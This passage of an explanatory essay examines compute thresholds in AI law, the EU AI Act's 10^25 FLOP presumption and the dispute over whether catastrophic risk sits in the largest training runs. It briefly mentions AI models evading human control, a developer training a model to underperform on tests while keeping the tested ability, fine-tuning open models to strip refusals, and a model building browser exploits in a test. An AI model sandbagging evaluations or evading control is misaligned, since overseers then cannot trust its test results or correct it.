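# Compute thresholds in AI law and the assumption that risk sits in the largest training runs

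## Training compute, frontier models and two views of where the danger lies

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, fixed in law, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on safety duties. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. California and other American states set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. A developer whose model exceeds the European threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of models below the threshold normally don't have these duties.

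A compute threshold makes sense only if catastrophic risk is related to the amount of computation. The usual, stronger assumption is that the risk lies in the largest training runs, which only a handful of companies can afford. Researchers disagree about that, partly because capable models that anyone can download are now only months behind the leading ones.

### Training runs and how to count them

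A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a structure known as the architecture. Before training, the numbers are arbitrary and the output is gibberish. During a training run, a program feeds the model text as tokens (words or parts of words), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better. The average error is the loss. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens, in a long stage called pre-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes a shorter stage after that, post-training, in which the developer tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding.

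Training a model is arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding. One arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which manufacturers give in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an NVIDIA A100, a common AI processor that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would keep some 5,300 chips busy for ten weeks, and 10^26 would take 53,000 chips. Heim and Koessler estimate the computing cost at roughly $7 million and $70 million respectively, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and trial runs.

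Nobody has to count the steps one by one. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, engineers rely on a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the correction afterwards takes about four more. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on curating training data, applies the rule to a range of small downloadable models. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, comes out at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the European threshold. Models known as mixtures of experts use only some of their parameters on each token, and the formula should count only those active parameters. Such a model can therefore have a very large total parameter count but modest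 training compute.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is dense, and Meta published both inputs: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The calculation is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which agrees with the figure Meta itself reported for pre-training. That is nearly four times the European line and less than two fifths of the American one. On training compute alone, the same model falls inside one set of rules and outside the other. (Meta's figure leaves out post-training. Whether a law should add that, or the compute behind a stronger model whose outputs served as training material, is a dispute of its own.)

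### Why a law needs a filter

Thousands of people and firms train small models, and a student can do it with a rented chip. Testing a model for its usefulness in a biological attack, or securing it against theft by a foreign state, costs far more than most of those models are worth. A regulator that required this work from every developer would overburden the harmless majority and receive more paperwork than it could handle.

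Ideally, the law would regulate only dangerous models. But Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) concede in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, that there is no rigorous way to tell before training whether a planned general model will have dangerous abilities. They still want a rule that applies before training, because some of the precautions concern the training itself. The law therefore needs a trigger, or test for who is covered, that developers can apply to a planned model.

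Training compute does this fairly well. It is a single number, the developer can estimate it before training starts, and it rises with the budget, so the duties fall on firms that can afford them. Heim and Koessler recommend it only as an "initial filter". In their scheme, the few models above the threshold get a closer look, and the results determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compare this with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which uses a count of 45 million monthly users to identify very large platforms and then requires them to assess their own risks.

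### Open weights

Llama 3.1 405B is also an open-weight model, meaning Meta put the trained parameters online for anyone to download, run and modify. Many of the leading companies instead keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, explains that a developer who publishes the weights can no longer tighten the filters, watch for suspicious use, cut off a customer or shut the model down. Users can share copies of the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on data of their choosing, until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer cannot recall the release, because every copy is complete and runs without the developer's servers.

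Even a restricted release can lead to a model's weights becoming public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week people had posted them on several websites.

Releasing a model's weights affects how its danger should be measured as well as how it should be controlled. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a hosted model can fairly be judged as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place, whereas an open-weight model should be judged by what a well-funded outsider could get out of it by fine-tuning. An open-weight model therefore reaches a given danger level at a lower apparent capability than a hosted one does. A compute threshold does not reflect this difference, since the FLOP count is the same either way.

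### The frontier-concentration view

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, and a near-frontier model matches what the leaders could do some months earlier. On the frontier-concentration view, catastrophic AI risk lies mainly in the few largest training runs.

Anderljung and colleagues gave the view its most influential form. Their concern is with general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as guiding a non-expert through making a biological weapon, or evading human control. They give three reasons to act early, while the model is still in its developer's hands. First, overall performance improves smoothly with scale, but particular abilities can arrive abruptly and no developer can test for everything, so the next record-setting model may be dangerous even if the present one is harmless. Second, safeguards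 on a model in public use are unreliable. Third, capabilities tend to spread through open release, theft or imitation. They mention 10^26 FLOP as a possible line, both as a mark of potential danger and as a level below which models could be exempt, though they say they have no definite recommendation.

Another argument is practical and concerns who is able to act. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 study of British AI policy, points out that developers can change the training data or teach a model to refuse, while businesses that use the model can do neither. According to the study, frontier systems will often be the first to show dangerous abilities, and a great many applications may come to depend on a few of them. A rule for a handful of companies would then reach a large part of the economy.

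### The diffusion view

On the diffusion view, the danger spreads to many developers and users as near-frontier capability becomes cheap and downloadable. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, explains the reasoning in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), which separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Someone who wants to know how fast the leading laboratories are advancing has a frontier target and can watch whichever systems are largest and most expensive that year. Someone who wants to keep terrorists from getting help with smallpox has a fixed-capability target. That capability stays the same but becomes cheaper to reproduce, often going within a couple of years from needing a world-class computing cluster to needing only a gaming chip in a laptop. Toner compares this to the uranium needed for a bomb shrinking every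 year, so that inspectors who began with enrichment plants would end up digging in gardens.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, puts the gap between frontier and publicly available capability at "at most a few months, not years". Kapoor and Narayanan object to controls on AI companies as a main defence because the defence then depends on a single chokepoint, which could fail if one discovery made training cheap. They would rather build resilience by screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying people to find software flaws, and helping hospitals and power grids defend themselves. Uren reaches the same conclusion about hacking in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as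 strong as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

The view has a mathematical version too. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a published estimate of how loss L falls as training compute C grows:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Because the exponent is small, each further tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller improvement than the last. Gundlach and colleagues then compare a leader, whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer whose budget never changes. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold), so the meek developer's effective compute grows about fourfold a year and the leader's about fourteenfold. The gap between them widens at first, then closes as both approach the floor of 1.7. With these numbers, it is widest a little over three years after the small budget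 was the state of the art. With an older estimate of the exponent, it is widest after about ten years. They call the period when the leaders are well ahead a "governance window", and conclude that restricting total compute may not keep frontier capability from becoming ubiquitous.

The result assumes that both developers train on a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure it holds for systems that learn by trial and error or from synthetic data. They also allow that a tiny difference in loss might decide a contest between adversaries, as in cyberattack and defence. In real models, they found that performance at a fixed price of use had converged quickly, but the evidence on training budgets was inconclusive.

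Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. She does not extend it to the risk that a very advanced system escapes human control, where she doubts that society could adapt as it usually does. She also thinks policies aimed at the frontier remain workable for frontier targets. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about cheap models and still disagree about a compute threshold, because one is worried about terrorists using AI and the other about the newest system escaping control.

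### Three claims inside the first view

The frontier-concentration view combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first-appearance claim is that dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest training runs. The confinement claim is that they stay there. The sufficiency claim is that regulating the largest runs is enough to control the risk.

The sufficiency claim depends on something close to both first appearance and confinement, but first appearance depends on neither of the other claims. A law might only require developers above the line to notify a regulator and report test results. If dangerous abilities do appear first in the largest runs, that law gives the regulator a useful warning, even if everyone can download an equivalent model a year later. Toner rejects long-term confinement but wants this sort of warning. She calls the delay between a frontier model and its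 cheap successors an "adaptation buffer", and favours testing at the leading companies so that defenders know what is coming.

The value of a duty to guard weights against theft also depends on how long a model's capabilities stay confined to its developer. Protecting one company's copy achieves little if a competitor publishes an equal model a few months later. Anderljung and colleagues do not believe that capabilities stay confined for long. They observe that other developers commonly reproduce or improve on new results within one to two years, and they worry that someone could take an open model from just below a threshold and train it past that threshold.

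Hardly anyone defends the sufficiency claim outright. Anderljung and colleagues describe frontier regulation as one part of a broader set of policies, and say that if millions of people could afford to build such models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and protecting against attacks. Heim and Anderljung, two prominent advocates of compute thresholds, also co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), whose premise is that controlling development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. More often, a legislature adopts the sufficiency claim by default, when it applies all its duties to prevent catastrophe only above a compute threshold and passes nothing else.

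This claim can also fail while the other two hold. Anderljung and colleagues mention a narrow drug-discovery system that researchers used to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They deliberately exclude such narrow systems from their definition of frontier AI because they think more targeted rules suit these systems better. That is reasonable if someone writes those rules.

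Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, finds that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, depends on the belief that ever larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capability, and argues that recent events have undermined that belief. If other methods can produce a dangerous ability in a model from a mid-sized run, that ability may no longer appear first in the largest run.

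## The reasoning that leads from compute to risk

The usual argument takes three steps to connect training compute, a count of arithmetic operations, with risks such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids. More compute lowers a model's loss, a lower loss lets the model do more kinds of things well, and a more capable model can do more harm. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, describe the same steps but concede that none of the three correlations is perfect, and they call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

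### From compute to loss

The first step has the most evidence. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data and compute, a kind of regularity researchers call a scaling law. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the ratio of parameters to data. They found that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they used, and that a smaller model trained on more text reached a lower loss for the same compute. Heim and Koessler conclude from the scaling laws that a regulator gains little by counting parameters and data separately, because developers aim for the best ratio of the two and the compute figure already reflects both.

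The curve that Gundlach and colleagues used estimates a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, from its training compute. The loss is about 0.143 above the curve's floor of 1.7 at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about 0.100 above it at the American threshold of 10^26. On this estimate, the tenfold increase in compute removes roughly 30% of the loss above the floor and lowers the total loss by a little over 2%, from 1.84 to 1.80.

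The curve is fitted to past models, and nothing guarantees that it will continue. The belief that it will hold for much larger models is called the scaling hypothesis. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, adds that researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than a hundred models, because each data point means training another one, and that some results have proved hard to reproduce. A law that helps a company plan its next training run may be useless for forecasting models trained with several orders of magnitude more compute. New architectures can also break the pattern. Hooker doubts that any prediction made before 2012 would have held after a new kind of neural network transformed image recognition that year.

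### From loss to capability

A low loss matters because a model that predicts chemistry papers or computer code very accurately has usually learned some chemistry or programming. Heim and Koessler cite several studies in which models with a lower loss also did better on practical tasks.

Different abilities also tend to improve together. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, compared how 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, rank the same models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For benchmarks from different categories, it was 0.68. This is fairly good support for speaking of a model's general capability, and for expecting a model that improves at everything else to improve at some harmful things too.

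Despite the correlation, a model can be stronger in some areas than in others. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on the institute's Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks. It had a record score in mathematics but was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

A bigger problem, which Anderljung and colleagues raised, is that particular abilities can arrive abruptly. Heim and Koessler attribute part of this to scoring. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, so a model whose answers are getting steadily closer scores zero for a long time and then suddenly succeeds. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of those tasks even larger models did better again. Hooker's scientific case centres on this unpredictability. She argues that researchers have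 confirmed scaling laws for loss on held-out text, but that results on practical tasks are murky. Code generation has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have been erratic.

A legislator needs to know whether a dangerous ability is likely to arrive around 10^25 FLOP, around 10^26 or somewhere else, but can't work this out from the scaling laws. The 2% difference in loss between the two thresholds might not matter, or it might be the difference between a model that makes mistakes in a laboratory protocol and one that doesn't.

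### From capability to severe harm

Heim and Koessler give two reasons why a more capable model is more dangerous. First, it can help people do more harm, or pursue a bad goal of its own more effectively. Second, it will have more users, who rely on it for more important things, so more people suffer if it fails. But a more capable model may also fail less often, which would offset some of the harm from wider use. Heim and Koessler admit that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

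Much of the harm also depends on the world outside the model. A given hacking ability does less damage if defenders use it to repair their software before attackers find the holes. The harm depends on how many people want to carry out an attack and have the means, and on how well hospitals and governments cope when one succeeds. None of these factors has a fixed relation to FLOP, and they can change while the model stays the same.

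Hacking in 2026 illustrates the gap between capability and harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the company Z.ai. The model studied security patches that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they fixed, and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Yet when Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and again in September, they found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Three months is a short time, and a survey of ordinary adults would probably miss an attack on a power company. The polls are therefore weak evidence about catastrophe, but they do suggest that harm need not immediately follow a jump in capability.

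### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using FLOP only as a first filter, not as a measure of risk. Their case for thresholds therefore holds even though compute correlates only loosely with capability, as long as FLOP has other advantages.

One advantage of compute as a measure is that a developer can estimate it before training, from the planned architecture and the amount of data. A large run occupies tens of thousands of chips, so the developer has commercial reasons to make the estimate accurate. The developer can then put strong security in place before there are any valuable weights to steal. Calculating the figure also costs very little.

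Outsiders can check the figure too. A cloud company that rents out chips knows roughly how much computation a customer has used, without seeing the customer's training data or model design. The figure is also hard to cheat on. A developer could train a model to do badly on a test while keeping the ability the test measures, but cutting compute to get under the threshold will normally produce a weaker model. This argument assumes that training methods stay the same. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2024)*, which considers compute an unusually good tool for regulators, also expects better hardware and software to weaken many of the controls built on it.

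Because training compute also tracks spending, a high threshold exempts small developers, but it exempts fewer of them as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. By then, a regulator that began with a handful of well-known companies would oversee many more, including some developers the threshold was meant to exempt.

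Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter the duties attached to it should be. When a model crosses a compute threshold, its developer should have to notify the government that the model exists and evaluate what it can do. Heim and Koessler also allow compute alone to trigger some precautions, such as protecting the weights, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. They cite a precedent from American environmental practice, where a full ecological assessment is done only if an initial check finds that a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration.

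They would also not use compute as a criterion in most AI law, because an employer's screening software can discriminate against applicants whatever its FLOP count, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

Heim and Koessler gave no single answer on where to set the threshold. In mid-2024 they considered the frontier to be 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A threshold at the bottom of that range, like the European one, would cover the best existing models, whose developers had said they were not dangerous but whose claims governments might want to check. A threshold at the top, like the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, would cover only models larger than any known to exist. They thought these were the most important to include because their abilities were the hardest to predict. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model above 10^26 FLOP in February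 2025, so the American threshold no longer covered only models that had yet to be built.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker wrote her essay while she was head of Cohere For AI, the research lab of the model developer Cohere. Cohere had an obvious interest in the matter and issued a guide for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, based on her work, but her arguments don't depend on that interest. She concludes that compute thresholds as governments have written them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

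Hooker's first argument is that the relation between compute and performance is changing too fast for a fixed compute threshold to work. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose over two years from an average of about 39% to about 77%. Many much larger models scored lower than the best small ones. Falcon 180B scored below Llama-3 8B, and BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, scored below Aya 23 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many. Hooker attributes the gains to cleaner training data, learning from the outputs of stronger models, and techniques applied after pre-training, most of which add little to the FLOP count.

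This comparison is weaker than it seems because it sorts models by parameters, while the laws count FLOP, and a small model can use as much training compute as a much larger one. Qwen3-8B, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, used as much as a dense model of BLOOM's size would need to train on 1.6 trillion tokens. Some small models are good partly because their developers trained them for a very long time. A compute threshold reflects that extra training, but not the better data and methods.

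Hooker's second argument is that regulators can't tell which amount of compute matters. If the threshold is too low, they have to deal with many harmless models, and if it is too high, it has no practical effect. When she wrote, no government had given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and no model in use had reached the American threshold. Some known harms grow with scale, including toxic text and the leaking of private information from the training data, but researchers had observed these in models far below either threshold.

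Hooker points to the Biden order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, such as protein sequences. A model called xTrimoPGLM had already used about six times that much compute, but Hooker saw no sign that it was decidedly riskier than earlier models. A developer could probably also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training set.

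Her third argument is that a FLOP count doesn't reflect what the developer did to make the model safe. Two models with the same count fall in the same category even if one has had thorough safety training and the other none. She also contrasts compute thresholds with fixed cut-offs in medicine. Doctors can use a fixed birth weight to decide which babies need extra care because the distribution of birth weights barely changes from decade to decade. The distribution of training compute shifts every year and is dominated by a few enormous models. She would prefer a threshold that changes with the field, and several measures instead of compute alone.

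Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what a threshold is for. Her two models with the same FLOP count would both go on to testing, and the tests would show which one refuses to help with a weapon. A first filter that sends too many models to testing creates unnecessary work for some developers. The European law also allows a developer to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

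The reply works against her third argument and much of the second, but less well against the first, because a filter can also miss dangerous models, which then never reach the tests that would have caught them. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose serious risks, and leave part of that problem to other laws. For the rest, they rely on regulators having time to adjust the threshold, because they expected the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually if at all. They also thought that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" rivals with orders of magnitude more compute. Whether a crude filter is good enough depends largely on whether these expectations were right.

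### How well compute has predicted capability

In ordinary pre-training, more compute does go with greater capability. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, plotted scores on two benchmarks against Epoch AI's compute estimates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, most models below 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that, each tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of about 12 percentage points. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the gain was about 17 points, with far more scatter.

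The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* makes a rougher calculation by combining compute estimates with measurements by METR, an organisation that times how long human experts need for the tasks a model can complete. Models trained with ten times the compute could complete tasks about five times as long. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because models with more compute are also mostly newer, and newer models benefit from better methods. Consistent with this, Denain found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 did better than older models trained with equal compute.

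Training done after pre-training has weakened the relationship further. In a 2025 essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra training in working through problems step by step. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hard mathematics problems, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. By the essay's estimate, the extra training probably used less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. On Denain's trend, a gain of 29 points on GPQA Diamond would correspond to roughly 250 times as much compute.

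That comparison needs some care, because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1-high also spends more computation on each answer. (*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance (2025)* warns that computation at the time of use could bring a model below a threshold up to the level of models above it.) But DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved similarly. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. So Heim and Koessler's expectation of slow change looks too confident. The Epoch essay supports them on a related point, though. It finds that this sort of training works only on a strong pre-trained model, which still takes a lot of compute to produce.

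All of these figures are for older models or for models whose developers publish enough to estimate their compute. Denain had to leave out o1 and many other top performers because nobody had a compute estimate for them. In July 2026 the largest known training run on Epoch AI's website was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier and which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For the closed models that have since taken the lead, the public figures appear to be informal guesses, some a little above 10^27. Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, but it can't be placed on Denain's graph because there is no reliable FLOP figure for it.

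Estimates of computing capacity are easier to find for whole companies than for individual models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a tool that estimates the capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers, but the tool can't show how much of it went into any one model. The European Commission may know more, since developers have to notify it when a model crosses the compute threshold. Outside researchers cannot currently test whether compute still predicts capability among the most advanced systems.

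### Whether danger appears first in the largest run

Taken literally, the first-appearance claim is already doubtful. It fitted the period up to GPT-4 well. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers would probably appear in them first. Since then, OpenAI has released GPT-5, which used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which are both smaller.

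The companies that did better with smaller runs were large, and they spent heavily on experiments to find out which training methods work. Epoch AI considers it likely that GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 once those experiments are included. The essay with Google DeepMind's writers criticizes current thresholds but still predicts that frontier capabilities will come from "the top of compute spend". The evidence therefore better supports the claim that new capabilities appear first at the developers with the most compute than the claim that they appear first in the largest single run. Even this is an inference from tests of general ability, since nobody has a long record of dangerous abilities to compare with FLOP.

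The reasoning that leads from compute to risk applies only to general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, need about a hundred times less compute than general models, and that data quality matters much more for them. Scaling laws for such tools are poorly established. There is little reason to expect the first dangerous tool to come from an especially large run.

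A compute threshold for general models can work even if the most dangerous model isn't the largest, as long as the first dangerous model is above the line. Grok 4 used about fifty times as much compute as the European line, so a developer would have to match it with a fiftieth of its compute to fall below that line. It used about five times as much as the American line, a gap that a few years of better methods could plausibly close. If the informal guesses for 2026 are correct, both margins have more than doubled, provided the developers at the frontier are still the ones that use the most compute.

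## The European Union's 10^25 presumption

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places its heaviest duties on general-purpose AI models with "high-impact capabilities", and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The company can try to show otherwise, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. The design is close to the crude first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, but in practice the threshold has almost alone determined which models face these duties. The Commission has not changed it since legislators agreed on it in 2023, and there is no public sign that the Commission has imposed the duties on a model below it.

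### From 10^23 to 10^25

The Act counts a model as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The articles give no figure for generality, but a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters should qualify if they were trained on a large amount of data. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, repeats that suggestion.

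In July 2025 the European Commission converted the suggestion into a compute threshold. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 as roughly the compute developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large data set. That estimate seems high. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, a dense model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP only after about 17 trillion tokens, which is more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so many billion-parameter models will fall well short of the threshold.

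The lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a versatile model below 10^23 can still qualify. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but as the law firm Freshfields points out in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Every provider of a general-purpose model (the company that puts it on the market) has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Qwen3-8B is above the threshold for general-purpose models and below the threshold for systemic risk.

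Article 51 sets out which models the Act classes as having systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm tied to the most advanced models. According to the text on the European Commission's website, *Article 51*, a model qualifies if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when cumulative training compute is "greater than 10^25". A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

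The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as those models improve, but the 10^25 threshold does not, and most of the later argument about the threshold comes from that mismatch.

### One model through the procedure

A training run as large as the one behind Llama 3.1 405B, about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would pass 10^25 a little over a quarter of the way through, but its developer would have to notify the Commission before then. Under Article 52, a developer must give notice within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, and one that has reserved the chips already knows. Legislators explained in a recital that training on this scale takes so much planning that providers know in advance that they will cross the threshold, and that early notice gives the regulator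 time to prepare.

Along with the notification, the company may argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The company has to prove this, and if the Commission doesn't find enough support for the argument, it rejects it and the classification stands. An obvious candidate for this exception is a poor model whose training run used compute inefficiently.

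The exception is harder to apply to a competent but dated model. By late 2026 a new model no better than Llama 3.1 405B would be far behind the leaders, so its provider could fairly deny that it matches "the most advanced" models. But the exception requires a reason why this particular model is not risky, and being two years behind is hardly a specific characteristic. The model would still be covered on a strict reading of the exception, but not on a reading that starts from the definition.

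If the classification stands, Article 55 adds four duties to the basic ones. The company must

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
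- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The Commission also has to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, though it may withhold trade secrets.

The duties are broad, and there are no official technical standards for meeting them. In other areas of EU product law, regulators presume that a firm complies if it follows such a standard. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write any for these duties. It instead points companies to a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, whose safety chapter is for models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, as reported in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta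 won't sign code of practice*. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Llama 3.1 405B has longer to comply than the imagined model because it was already on the market when the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Providers of such models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Designation below the line

A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP falls below the presumption's threshold, but the Commission can still designate it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel, which Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* describes as a body of 60 independent experts. The panel may send an alert, with reasons, when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The Commission can then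 investigate, but the alert doesn't oblige it to designate the model.

For the decision itself, the Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
- training compute, or a combination of stand-ins such as estimated cost, training time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, with the state of the art for each;
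- benchmarks and evaluations, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use;
- reach in the EU's internal market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

Two of the seven criteria do not concern how the model was built. The criterion on business reach would cover a model trained with little compute that half of Europe's hospitals had come to depend on, while neither the presumption in Article 51 nor any of the American compute thresholds would. The criterion about biological sequences is relevant to specialised biological tools, although the Commission can use it only for models that are also general-purpose.

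The annex doesn't weight the criteria and sets a cut-off only for the number of business users, so nobody can calculate in advance whether a model will qualify. This lets the Commission deal with models the legislators didn't foresee, but it would probably also make designation slow and open to challenge in court, because below the threshold the burden of proof is on the Commission rather than the provider. A designated provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons.

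The Commission could make the tool more precise by updating Annex XIII through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the main Act empowers it to adopt. It put that work aside early in 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, based on an internal document, that the designation criteria were among the rules the Commission had "de-prioritized" for the year.

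### Why an open licence stops helping

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from two of the four basic duties, which are to prepare technical documentation and to give information to downstream businesses. Those based outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of their training data. The reasoning is that publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already gives the public much of what the paperwork would contain.

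The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or adds restrictions above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so it would probably not qualify. Qwen3-8B's licence, Apache 2.0, has no such terms.

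The open-source exemption ends once a model has systemic risk, and all the duties then apply. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic report on the first months of enforcement, mentions this among the points that companies should not overlook. The exemption rests on transparency, which doesn't make a model less useful for an attack. The developer also can't recall an open release. Legislators singled out planned open-source releases in the recital on early notification, noting that compliance may be harder to achieve afterwards.

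An open-weight model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP keeps its exemption unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. DeepSeek's best-known models were trained with just under that amount, according to the company's figures.

### Models that stay inside the company

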